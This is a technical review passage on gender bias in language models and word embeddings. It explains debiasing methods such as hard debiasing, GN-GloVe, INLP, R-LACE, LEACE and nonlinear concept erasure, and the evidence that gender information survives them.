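English speakers can also give clues to their gender through style. Studies have found that women on average use more hedges ("maybe", "I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and collective words ("we", "our"). In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested whether such phrasing affects a language model's answers. They took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two versions, one with more of these features and one with fewer. GPT-4 and three open models then answered both versions.

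Requests written in the style more common among women got answers with shorter words and simpler sentences, most consistently for emails. GPT-4's answers were also less formal, with its emails averaging 60.2 on a formality scale, compared with 63.1 for the other style. Answers were also shorter, mainly in GPT-4's emails. In a separate test, Van Koevering and Field added an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name, which had no significant effect on length, complexity or formality. Removing names from requests would therefore not change the effect of phrasing.

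Some of this effect may come from awkward wording or stray pronouns in the rewrites. Raters scored the rewrites in the women's style 3.35 out of 5 for realism, against 4.33 for the others. In one published example, a request for a sailing instructor's cover letter, the rewrite added the words "her passion for the water", although the original never mentioned the instructor's gender.

The two versions of the requests differed by 15 points on the formality scale, and the resulting emails differed by only three. Van Koevering and Field argue that the models were not just copying the style of the request, because a request's formality poorly predicted the answer's formality. But even a weak tendency to copy could explain a three-point gap.

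A model may also be reacting to the hedging itself rather than to the writer's perceived gender. A man who hedges would then get the same plain answer as a woman who hedges. Women would still get more such answers if they hedge more often when writing to chatbots, which the experiment did not test. A plainer email also isn't necessarily worse. When GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of its own job applications and resignation letters, it most often rated the two writers equally competent. Otherwise, it preferred the answer to the more direct request 25 times and the answer to the less direct request 11 times.

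The finding about names applies only to signatures. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) tested 13 models in 16 languages and found that every model changed its persuasive wording according to the recipient's gender.

Style can also reveal the gender of the person a text describes. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (Alexander, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,992 letters for applicants to an American training programme in anaesthesiology. A small language model trained to classify the letters by gender was right 99.9% of the time when only the applicants' names had been removed. When the researchers also changed every male word on a long list to its female counterpart, such as "he" to "she" and "father" to "mother", and retrained the model, its accuracy fell to 63%.

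Because 69% of the letters were about men, answering "man" every time would have been more accurate than the classifier, whose 63% accuracy Alexander and colleagues describe as well above chance. The classifier recognised about 40% of the letters about women and 74% of those about men, which averages 57% when both genders are weighted equally, compared with 50% for guessing. The letters still contained weak clues to gender, including "delightful", "wonderful" and "humanitarian" for women, and "humble", "military" and "combat" for men.

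When the researchers hid the most revealing nouns, verbs and adjectives, the average fell only to 56%. Llama 2, a larger model, appeared to lose much more of its ability to identify gender, but a program would get the same scores by calling almost every applicant a man.

Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that hiding these words also hides good qualities and important experience. For example, "combat" may be a clue to gender, but it may also describe what an applicant did before medical school.

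### Is a stereotype part of a word's meaning?

The same difficulty arises for single words. A language model learns what "nurse" means from how people use the word, and they use it expecting that a nurse will probably be a woman. Readers sometimes need to know about this expectation, for example to understand why a writer put "male" before "nurse". On this view, social expectations are part of what a word means in use, so an engineer who removes them changes the word's meaning. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply a similar idea to people, arguing that social patterns help make up the category of sex.

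These expectations can also last a long time. *When More Data Is Not Enough* describes an experiment in which researchers continued training BERT on English from different decades between the 1910s and the 2010s. They compared the resulting models with the shares of women and men in occupations in the 1950s, 1970s and 1990s. The pattern of correlations was nearly identical for all three decades, which suggests that language preserves a stable stereotype of men's and women's work. That stability makes the stereotype hard to remove.

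The main reply to the argument is that we can distinguish a word's definition from the stereotype attached to it. One test is to deny the gender the word suggests and see whether the sentence contradicts itself. "My nurse is a man" is an ordinary sentence, while "My grandmother is a man" needs some explanation. Models reflect this difference only partly. In Kotek and colleagues' experiment, models added a gender more often for titles and family words than for jobs, but they still made nurses women.

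In a well-known riddle, a father and son are in a car crash, and the father dies. At the hospital, the surgeon looks at the boy and says, "I can't operate. He's my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. This is fair because "surgeon" doesn't mean a man, but the riddle is only puzzling because many people expect one. A language model with only the word's definition could solve the riddle easily, but it would need information about that expectation to explain why people find it hard. It can use the information for this purpose without assigning a gender to every surgeon it writes about. The word's social meaning is therefore a good reason to preserve the information in the model, but not to let it determine pronouns.

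Context can change how much a stereotype influences a model, but it shouldn't change the influence of a definition in the same way. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models*, had models choose pronouns. The choices correlated with cultural stereotypes when a sentence stood alone, but adding a little uninformative context weakened or removed the correlation. This suggests that the stereotype is a default that other words can override. The choices did not become more sensible, however, because irrelevant details, such as the gender of a pronoun for somebody else, influenced them instead.

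"Pregnant" is harder to classify. "The pregnant patient is a man" is not a contradiction, because some transgender men become pregnant. But the link between pregnancy and women is a fact about bodies rather than a stereotype, and a model that wrote about pregnant men as often as pregnant women would be badly wrong. An engineer who keeps only definitional gender would remove this valid association. Any method that erases gender from a model's internal representations carries the same risk.

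The test also gives different results for different senses of the same word. "Nurse" is neutral as a job title, but to nurse a baby usually means to breastfeed it. "Grandfather" is male by definition when it means a relative, but Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that it has another sense in "to grandfather a regulation", which means to exempt existing cases from a new rule. This sense has nothing to do with gender, and "to grandmother a regulation" has no meaning. A program that swaps gendered words from a list would produce that phrase unless someone had written an exception. A word embedding has only one vector for "grandfather", so making "grandfather" and "grandmother" equally close to "regulation" removes part of what "grandfather" means.

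## Removing the gender direction from word vectors

The best-known way to debias a word embedding is to find the gender direction and subtract it from the vector of every word that should be neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed this method in 2016, along with a formula for measuring the bias. The method removes almost all the bias that this formula measures, but two other researchers showed in 2019 that words still group by gender after the subtraction.

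### Finding the direction

A direction taken from a single pair of words is unreliable, because every pair has its quirks. "Man" can be an exclamation ("oh man!") or a verb ("man the station"), and "woman" has neither use. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: she/he, her/his, woman/man, Mary/John, herself/himself, daughter/son, mother/father, gal/guy, girl/boy and female/male. They subtracted one vector from the other in each pair and looked for the direction that the ten differences have most in common. The technique, principal component analysis, picks the vector g of length 1 that maximises

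Σᵢ ((xᵢ − yᵢ) · g)²

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the two words of pair i. This vector, the first principal component, accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. Ten random vectors have no such dominant direction.

The method also needs a list of words to leave alone. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions and their own judgement to choose 218 gender-specific words, such as "queen" and "sperm", from a vocabulary of 26,377, and treated the rest as neutral. A classifier trained on this list then picked out 6,449 gender-specific words among the 3 million in the full embedding. Some of the choices are debatable. The list includes "beard" and "ballerina" but excludes clothing, on the grounds that people of every gender wear any type of clothing.

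A neutral word has direct bias if it lies closer to words for one gender than to words for the other. To measure this for a whole embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues averaged over the set N of neutral words:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

The exponent c sets how strictly the formula measures bias. With c = 1, the score is the average absolute cosine between the neutral words and g, which was 0.08 for 327 occupations. With c = 0, a word with even a tiny gender component counts as fully biased, which might suit an admissions system where no preference is acceptable.

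A direct bias of 0.08 is hard to judge as large or small. Two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046, so the occupations lean towards one gender or the other by more than chance, but g is still a small part of a typical vector. The score also depends on the number of dimensions. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, trained vectors with different numbers of dimensions on the same Wikipedia articles and found that direct bias shrank towards zero as dimensions were added. They think this is a general property of cosines in many dimensions, not a real fall in bias.

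The direction g may also fit some of the word pairs badly. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) proves that the formula can therefore overestimate or underestimate bias. In its counterexample, a word equally similar to both groups gets the maximum score, while a word clearly more similar to one group gets zero.

### Neutralise and equalise

Hard debiasing, the stronger of the two methods that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed, has two steps. The first, neutralise, removes the gender component from each neutral word w and rescales the remainder to length 1:

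w_g = (w · g) g

new w = (w − w_g) / ‖w − w_g‖

After this step, "nurse" has no component along g, but it may still be closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather" because those two words also differ in other directions. "Babysit", for example, is much closer to "grandmother".

The second step, equalise, deals with this. For each pair, the method averages the two vectors and removes the average's gender component, leaving a shared part ν. It then rebuilds the words as

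ν + r g and ν − r g, where r = √(1 − ‖ν‖²)

Equalising makes a pair such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" differ only along the gender direction, g. A neutralised word such as "babysit" has no component along g, so it is equally similar to both. But equalising also removes legitimate differences between the two words, such as the legal sense of "grandfather".

Soft debiasing applies one matrix, T, to every vector and chooses T to minimise the weighted sum of two penalties. One grows when the similarities between words change, and the other grows when neutral words keep a gender component. A weight, λ, sets the balance between them. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a λ of 0.2; a very large λ gives the same result as neutralising. In their tests, soft debiasing removed fewer stereotypes than hard debiasing, and later research has mostly examined the hard version.

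### The crowd test

Bolukbasi and colleagues evaluated hard debiasing by repeating their test in which crowd workers judged 150 analogies. The number judged stereotypical fell from 29 to 9, and the number judged appropriate stayed close to 72. The debiased vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to x" with "physician" instead of "nurse". They also scored about as well as before on standard tests of word similarity and analogy.

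Bolukbasi and colleagues describe the cut-off for a stereotype as five of the ten raters, but the votes they list match a cut-off of six. With a cut-off of five, the number of stereotypes falls from 38 to 13 after debiasing. The drop is about two-thirds with either cut-off.

The crowd test confirms that hard debiasing removed g from neutral words, but it could not have detected stereotypes encoded in other directions. The program searches for pairs whose difference runs in the same direction as "she" minus "he", which after equalising is g. Two neutralised words have no component along g, so their difference has none either, and the program can never select them as a pair. All nine remaining stereotypical pairs, including "hostess"/"bartender" and "maid"/"housekeeper", contain a word from the list of 218 that the method left alone.

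### One coordinate for gender

*Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes two problems with subtracting gender from finished vectors. The method relies on a classifier to identify gender-neutral words, so if the classifier mislabels a gender-specific word as neutral, the word loses gender information it should keep. Some uses, such as medicine, also need information about gender. The paper's alternative, GN-GloVe, trains new vectors that store gender in the last coordinate, which users can keep or drop.

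GN-GloVe minimises a sum of three terms:

J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_G is the ordinary GloVe objective. J_D pushes words that are male by definition away from words that are female by definition in the last coordinate. J_E penalises any component that neutral words have along the gender direction in the other coordinates. The program re-estimates this direction on each pass through the data by averaging the differences between known pairs of male and female words.

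On average, occupation words had a component of 0.080 along the line between "he" and "she" in ordinary GloVe vectors, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 in GloVe vectors after hard debiasing. GN-GloVe removed less direct bias than hard debiasing, but it better distinguished gender definitions from stereotypes. In one test, a program had to choose which of four word pairs best matched "he" and "she". One pair differed by definition (waiter and waitress), one by stereotype (doctor and nurse), and two had nothing to do with gender (such as dog and cat). The program chose the definitional pair 97.7% of the time with GN-GloVe, 84.1% with hard debiasing and 80.2% with ordinary GloVe.

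Zhao and colleagues also tested the vectors in a program that identifies whom a pronoun refers to. In "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous", "he" refers to the CEO, which fits the stereotype. With "she", the sentence goes against it. Using ordinary GloVe vectors, the program scored 30.2 points higher on sentences that fit the stereotype than on sentences that went against it. The gap was 15.7 points after hard debiasing, 20.5 with GN-GloVe and 16.1 with GN-GloVe minus its gender coordinate. Both methods therefore reduced bias in a practical task, but at least half the gap remained.

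### Associations between neutral words

Bolukbasi and colleagues recognised that neutral words can also be biased in relation to one another, which they called indirect bias. In their example, "receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", plausibly because people associate both receptionists and softball with women. Deleting every gendered word from the vocabulary would leave this association in place.

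To estimate how much of the similarity between two words w and v comes from gender, they removed g from both words and measured the change:

β(w, v) = [w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (‖w⊥‖ ‖v⊥‖)] / (w · v)

Here w⊥ is w with its gender component removed. By this formula, gender accounts for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", but almost none of the similarity between "pitcher" and "softball".

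A small example shows what the formula leaves out. Suppose word vectors had only three coordinates. The first is gender, the second is context (the company a word keeps), and the third is everything else:

| Word | Original vector | After removing gender and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| captain | (−0.6, −0.64, 0.48) | (0, −0.8, 0.6) |

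Removing the gender direction reduces the gender components of "nurse", "receptionist" and "captain" from size 0.6 to zero, so direct bias also falls from 0.6 to zero. But the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" falls only from 0.872 to 0.8, and the similarity between "nurse" and "captain" moves only from −0.872 to −0.8. "Nurse" and "receptionist" are therefore still grouped together, apart from "captain".

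For "nurse" and "receptionist", β is (0.872 − 0.8) / 0.872, or about 8%. This is correct only if the context coordinate is unrelated to gender. If the two words appear in similar contexts partly because writers use both mainly about women, some of the remaining 0.8 is also due to gender but is not included in β. After neutralising, β is zero for every pair of neutral words, however they cluster.

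Bolukbasi and colleagues had no independent measure of indirect bias to test their method against, so they looked at examples. Before debiasing, the occupations nearest the "softball" end of the line between "softball" and "football" were "pitcher", "bookkeeper", "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress". After debiasing, they were "pitcher", "infielder", "major leaguer", "bookkeeper" and "investigator". This is an improvement, although "bookkeeper" remains.

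### What survives

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested systematically for indirect bias. They compared hard-debiased word2vec vectors with the originals, and GN-GloVe with ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text. They excluded the words that each method treats as gendered by definition and labelled each remaining word male or female by its position between "he" and "she" in the original vectors. They then checked whether the debiased vectors still reflected those labels.

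The first experiment used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters based only on how close their vectors were. The algorithm was not given the gender labels. Clusters unrelated to gender would match those labels about half the time.

In the next two experiments, Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had a male label and correlated this number with the word's original bias, first for the whole vocabulary and then for occupations.

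They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and had it predict the labels of 4,000 others from their vectors.

| Experiment | Original word2vec | Hard-debiased | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters matching gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, occupations | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
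| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

The remaining experiments used the WEAT, the association test described earlier, with men's and women's names. In the debiased vectors, the names still differed in their closeness to career and family words, to mathematics and arts words, and to science and arts words. All six results were statistically significant, though the science and arts result for hard debiasing was barely so (p = 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05).

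Debiasing had some effect. The classifier's error rate on word2vec vectors rose from under 2% to about 11%, and the correlation for occupations fell noticeably. But the gender information the methods were supposed to remove was still easy to recover. GN-GloVe did better than hard debiasing on clusters and worse on everything else in the table. The results can differ this way because k-means finds only the most prominent division among the words, while a trained classifier can use fainter differences.

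How much bias survives also depends on how the method is applied. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, neutralised every word, including the gendered ones, and skipped the equalise step. The same kind of classifier then reached 70.2% on word2vec and 75.7% on GloVe, well below 88.88% but still far better than guessing. The association of names with career and family also remained strong on word2vec, with its effect size falling from 1.62 to 1.33.

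### Why the groups survive

Gonen and Goldberg argue that the gender direction measures how strongly a word is associated with gender but is not the source of that association. An embedding algorithm places "nurse" according to all the words around it in text, which include "she" and "her" but many more words like "caring" or "ward". If writers use certain words more often about women, those words also affect the position of "nurse". The component of "nurse" along g indicates this pattern well, but removing that component leaves most of the pattern in the other 299 dimensions.

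Removing the gender direction g barely changes the similarity between typical occupation words. If two word vectors of length 1 have gender components a and b, removing g lowers their dot product by a × b. The average size of the component for occupations was 0.08, and 0.08 × 0.08 is 0.0064. Two such occupations with a similarity of 0.500 would therefore have a similarity of 0.497 after neutralising and rescaling. Gender can still account for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" because β measures a share of the similarity, and when two words have little similarity, even a small change can be a large share of it.

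*Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (George, Chew and Needell, 2023) uses invented words to show how such groups form. The researchers made up 20 adjectives and 20 nouns and called half of each feminine and half masculine. To ordinary text they added 32,000 sentences of the form "she/he is an [adjective] [noun]", in which each word appeared three times as often with the pronoun of its assigned gender as with the other. Each feminine adjective appeared with each feminine noun 100 times, 90 of them with "she". It appeared with each masculine noun 60 times, half with each pronoun.

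These counts assume that the pronoun is the only link between adjectives and nouns. Three-quarters of the adjectives after "she" are feminine, and so are three-quarters of the nouns, so matching words appear together more often. Deleting every pronoun would leave the counts at 100 for matching words and 60 for mismatched ones. In GloVe vectors trained on this text, the invented adjectives and nouns had an association of almost 2, the maximum on the WEAT. Because these words had no meaning, gender alone had produced the groups.

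In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved that, under certain conditions, subtracting the gender direction gives the same result as training on unbiased text, but only for the word pairs used to define that direction. A word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still lean towards "policeman" or "policewoman". They suggest that a few word pairs may not cover everything about gender, which raises the question of whether removing more than one direction would help.

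Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, tried removing more directions from GloVe, word2vec and FastText embeddings. The first principal component accounted for about 48% of the variation among their gendered pairs, and the first ten for more than 93%. Removing the first brought direct bias close to zero, as expected, because direct bias is defined by a direction of this kind. Removing more had an erratic effect on WEAT scores, which sometimes rose again. It also moved the vectors further from their original positions, and words lost more of their original neighbours.

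Vargas and Cotterell tested whether gender lies along a curve that a straight line only partly captures. Their nonlinear versions of hard debiasing did no better than the original. They caution that another nonlinear method might do better, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that some later ones reduce a classifier's accuracy on GloVe vectors to about 53%.

### Topic or gender?

Words that group together may be about the same thing. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, argue that the groups Gonen and Goldberg found could reflect other relations, such as different types of occupation, that happen to coincide with gender stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues had similarly pointed out that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean towards men but would be close even without stereotypes. George and colleagues add that nobody knows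 how scattered stereotyped words should be, because a word's stereotype depends partly on its ordinary meaning.

The words in the clustering experiment support this objection. The most female words included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "diets", and the most male included "rookie", "teammates" and "knee surgery". An algorithm that separated clothes and childcare from sport would match the gender labels quite well without relying on any stereotype about sportswomen. Some words, such as "mums", are gendered by definition but were missing from the list of exclusions. The 92.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much stereotyping survives.

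But topic can't explain everything. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) compares the nearest neighbours of "nurse" under several methods. In the original word2vec vectors, they include "seamstress" and "schoolteacher". After hard debiasing, they still include "schoolteacher" and "housekeeper". If topic alone determined the neighbours, we would expect words such as "clinic", "hospital" and "patient", which the paper's own method produces. Schoolteaching and housekeeping have little in common with nursing except that all three are jobs people expect women to do.

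George and colleagues looked for stereotypes that topic would not predict. They compared eight adjectives that people associate with women, such as "fussy" and "sentimental", with ten that people associate with men, such as "handsome" and "boastful". In ordinary GloVe vectors, the feminine adjectives were closer to jobs held mostly by women and the masculine ones to jobs held mostly by men, with an effect size of 1.14. The feminine adjectives were also closer to the arts, and the masculine ones to mathematics and science. Swapping gendered words in the training text barely changed these associations. Topic may explain part of these results too, since poems are often sentimental and therapists have to be sympathetic, but it does not explain as easily why "handsome" would be associated with engineers.

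This uncertainty makes it hard to judge later repairs. *Double-Hard Debias* (2020) removes one more direction before hard debiasing. Clusters of the 500 most male and 500 most female words then match gender only 52.3% of the time, but the figure is 56.7% for the top 1,000 words of each gender and 71.0% for the top 100.

*MDR Cluster-Debias* (2020) scatters word vectors to break up their clustering by gender. Its best version was the only method in the comparison that stopped a classifier from identifying gender-stereotyped words, but another version still showed gender bias on one of three WEAT tests. The vectors also became less useful for sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive or negative. Breaking up the clusters can separate words that belong together, and it does not necessarily remove a particular stereotype.

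A program that sorts job applications may treat a group of words alike whether they share a topic or a stereotype. Gonen and Goldberg worry mainly about a résumé classifier that learns from past hiring decisions that favoured men. Suppose it learns to mark down "softball" and "receptionist". If "netball" and "hairdresser" have similar vectors, it will tend to mark them down too, even though all four words have a gender component of zero.

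## Erasing gender from a model's internal representations

Gonen and Goldberg trained a classifier to recover gender from debiased word vectors, showing that the vectors still encode it. Other researchers turned that test into a debiasing method. They train a probe to predict gender, then change the vectors until the probe fails. The method also works on vectors that represent longer texts, such as the single vector BERT produces for a biography.

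### Which probes have to fail

Concept erasure means changing representations so that a particular kind of probe can no longer recover a property. A linear probe multiplies each number in a representation by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a cut-off. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can also combine the numbers in other ways, for instance by multiplying them together.

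Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. Women are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), men are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and all four points are equally common. Neither number alone is related to gender, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so a nonlinear probe can be right every time.

*LEACE* (2023) therefore defines erasure relative to a class of probes, V, which includes probes that ignore the representation and always make the same prediction. Gender is erased for V if no probe in V has a lower average loss than the best of these constant probes. The loss penalizes wrong predictions more heavily when the probe is more confident in them. In the four-point example, gender is already erased for linear probes but not for neural networks.

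### One direction or many

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP first trains a linear probe to predict gender. The probe's weights form a vector θ, and INLP removes that direction from every representation, just as hard debiasing removes the gender direction from neutral words. The first probe then gives the same output for every input, but a new probe can often still beat chance because several directions partly track gender. INLP therefore trains another probe, removes its direction too, and repeats until new probes no longer beat chance. Each round removes one dimension from the representation, along with anything else that dimension encoded.

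Many of INLP's rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed only the direction between the average vectors of the two groups. This gave about as much protection against linear probes as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed words' nearest neighbours less. INLP scored better on the WEAT, but according to the paper, its extra rounds probably don't remove subtler forms of bias.

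Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treat erasure as a game. One player chooses a probe θ to predict gender as well as possible. The other chooses a projection P, which deletes k directions, to make the prediction as bad as possible:

min over θ, max over P: Σₙ loss(yₙ, θ · Pxₙ)

Here yₙ is the gender label of word or text n. INLP deletes the direction that the current probe uses, whereas the solution to this game is the deletion that most harms every linear probe. For linear regression, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the best single direction to delete is the covariance between the representations and the labels, and that INLP generally starts with a different direction. They found no such formula for the classifiers that researchers normally use as probes. Their method, R-LACE, alternates between improving the probe and improving the projection,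 and allows blends of projections to make the search easier.

"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" tested R-LACE on GloVe vectors for words that lean male or female. A linear probe initially separated the two groups perfectly. Deleting one R-LACE direction cut its accuracy to almost 50%, which is chance, while INLP had not reached chance after deleting 20. Deleting up to ten of the principal components used in Bolukbasi and colleagues' method did not significantly change the probe's accuracy. R-LACE also roughly halved the association of men's and women's names with mathematics and the arts, from a WEAT effect size of 1.57 to 0.80. The similarities between words still matched human judgements about as well as before.

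However, two nonlinear probes, a classifier with a curved boundary and a neural network with one small hidden layer, each recovered gender from the same vectors with over 90% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore advise using such vectors only as input to linear classifiers. This is a serious restriction because most language models are deep nonlinear networks.

### Matching the averages

*LEACE* proves that linear erasure succeeds, meaning no linear probe can predict gender better than a constant answer, if and only if the representations of women and men have the same average.

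One half of the proof relies on the fact that a linear probe's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average representation. Nearly all probes are trained to minimise a convex loss, and with such a loss, the average loss over a group is at least as large as the loss for the group's average output. If both groups have the same average representation, the probe therefore does no better than one that gives everyone the same answer. The other half shows that gender has not been erased if the averages differ, because a probe that gives the best constant answer can lower its loss by shifting its weights slightly in the direction of the difference.

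The theorem covers a probe's loss but not its accuracy. In the four-point example, women and men both average (0, 0), yet a linear probe that labels people as women when their two numbers add up to more than 1 correctly labels three of the four points. Ordinary training would not produce this probe, because its loss is higher than the loss from giving everyone the same prediction.

Many edits make the averages equal, including one that replaces every representation with zeros. LEACE, the method that gives the paper its name (short for least-squares concept erasure), is the edit that changes the representations least, measured by the average squared distance they move. Its formula is

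r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average of all the representations. The matrix W rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. P keeps only the part that varies with gender, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The method then subtracts the result from x. With two genders, and a covariance matrix Σ that has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − [d · Σ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [d · Σ⁻¹d] × d

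where d is the women's average minus the men's.

A small example shows why the covariance matters. Suppose a representation has two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 2, and their covariance is 1. Women and men differ on average only in the first number. Setting that number to 0 moves the representations by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE replaces it with half the second number, which is the best linear estimate of the first, and this reduces the average squared distance to 1.5. The replacement doesn't restore the average difference between women and men, because their average second number is the same.

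LEACE needs no training and ran about 100 times faster than R-LACE in the paper's tests. This makes it practical to erase a concept at every layer of a large model, starting with the first and fitting each edit to the output of the layers already edited. *LEACE* tested this on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. LLaMA 7B's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently relies on grammar to predict words. The paper did not repeat the experiment with gender, a much narrower concept.

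### Biographies and professions

Researchers can use Bias in Bios, a dataset that Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues released in 2019, to test whether erasure makes a program fairer. It contains short biographies from the web (399,423 in a common version), each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. Researchers turn each biography into a vector with BERT and train a classifier to predict the profession from the vector.

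For each profession y, they measure the gender gap in accuracy:

gap(y) = (share of women in y labelled y) − (share of men in y labelled y)

If the classifier recognises 90% of female nurses and 70% of male nurses, the gap for nurses is 0.2. The root mean square of the gaps over all professions gives an overall score. Researchers also correlate the gaps with the share of women in each profession. A high correlation means that the classifier tends to do better on women in jobs held mostly by women, and better on men in jobs held mostly by men, so it is more likely to miss a male nurse or a female surgeon.

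Ravfogel and colleagues applied R-LACE and INLP to vectors from an unmodified BERT:

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Overall gap | Correlation with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 | 0.813 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 | 0.680 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 | 0.816 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 | 0.604 |

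After R-LACE, a linear probe was about as accurate as always guessing the more common gender, which would be right 53.5% of the time. Accuracy on professions barely fell, but three-quarters of the overall gender gap remained. R-LACE removed an even smaller share of the gap when BERT had been fine-tuned to predict professions. The gap shrank only from 0.123 to 0.117, even though the probe's accuracy on gender fell from 96.9% to 54.6%.

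The theorem helps explain this. The gap compares people within one profession, but linear erasure matches only the average of all women with the average of all men, not female nurses with male nurses.

LEACE did better at first. *LEACE* reports that the overall gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and the correlation between the gaps and the share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. Accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the erased vectors, its accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two-thirds of the improvement. The retrained classifier probably relied on other features that predict a profession better for one gender than the other. A developer who erases gender and then trains a new system on the results can therefore expect a smaller benefit than the one measured before retraining.

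### Erasure against nonlinear probes

Kernels offer one way to extend linear erasure. A kernel measures how similar two representations would be if each were expanded into a longer list of features. A polynomial kernel, for example, adds products of the original numbers, including the product that separates women from men in the four-point example. A linear method applied to the expanded features can therefore remove some nonlinear information.

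*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas et al., 2022) applied R-LACE to kernel features, then trained a network to convert the results back into ordinary vectors. This mostly worked against a probe that used the same kernel. The probe's accuracy at predicting gender from GloVe vectors fell from over 99% to an average of 59% for polynomial kernels and 69% for Gaussian ones.

Erasing gender with one kernel did not stop most other probes from recovering it. Regardless of the kernel used for erasure, probes with polynomial, Gaussian or Laplace kernels recovered gender with 89% to 98% accuracy, and a small neural network reached 97%. Even a polynomial probe with different settings from the polynomial eraser reached 98%. Only linear probes, sigmoid probes and probes that blended all the kernels equally stayed closer to chance, at 49% to 65%. Nonlinear erasure also did no better than linear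 erasure on the WEAT, where the association of names with science and the arts fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 with every kernel.

LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, tries to make the whole distribution of representations the same for women and men, not just the average. Let k(a, b) be a similarity score that falls from 1 towards 0 as two representations move apart. LEOPARD measures the difference between the groups as

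D² = (average k between two women) + (average k between two men) − 2 × (average k between a woman and a man)

For the kernels LEOPARD uses, and with unlimited data, D² is zero only if the two distributions are identical. LEOPARD searches for a projection that makes D² small while keeping a chosen number of dimensions. Its better version applies LEACE first, because matching distributions on a finite sample can leave linear traces of gender.

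On GloVe vectors, LEOPARD left a nonlinear probe barely able to sort words into male, female and neutral, with 36.3% accuracy against 33.3% for guessing. Gender was harder to erase from biographies, where LEOPARD had to keep only 150 dimensions to bring gender accuracy down to 55.9%, and profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. A milder version with 250 dimensions kept profession accuracy at 70.1%. The overall gap then fell from 0.156 to 0.106, and its correlation with the share of women in a profession fell from 0.84 to 0.13. The remaining gaps were no longer strongly tied to which gender dominates a job, but they were not much smaller than after R-LACE, which reduced accuracy far less.

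Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) reduced this loss of accuracy in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train an encoder that turns a representation x into a new representation z, and a decoder that rebuilds x from z and the person's gender. The decoder receives gender separately, so z does not need to contain it, and training penalizes any statistical dependence between z and gender. When the method was applied to BERT's vectors for Bias in Bios, professions could still be predicted with about 74% accuracy, and gender with only about 56%. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator, the best earlier method, had a profession accuracy of 56% to 61%.

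Simai and colleagues also prove that if the decoder rebuilds x perfectly and z is independent of gender, then z keeps all the information in x except gender. The proof assumes that the information worth keeping is independent of gender, but profession is not, since some professions are mostly female and others mostly male. Small departures from this assumption did little harm in a simulation. However, training does not guarantee that the decoder will rebuild x perfectly or that z will be independent of gender.

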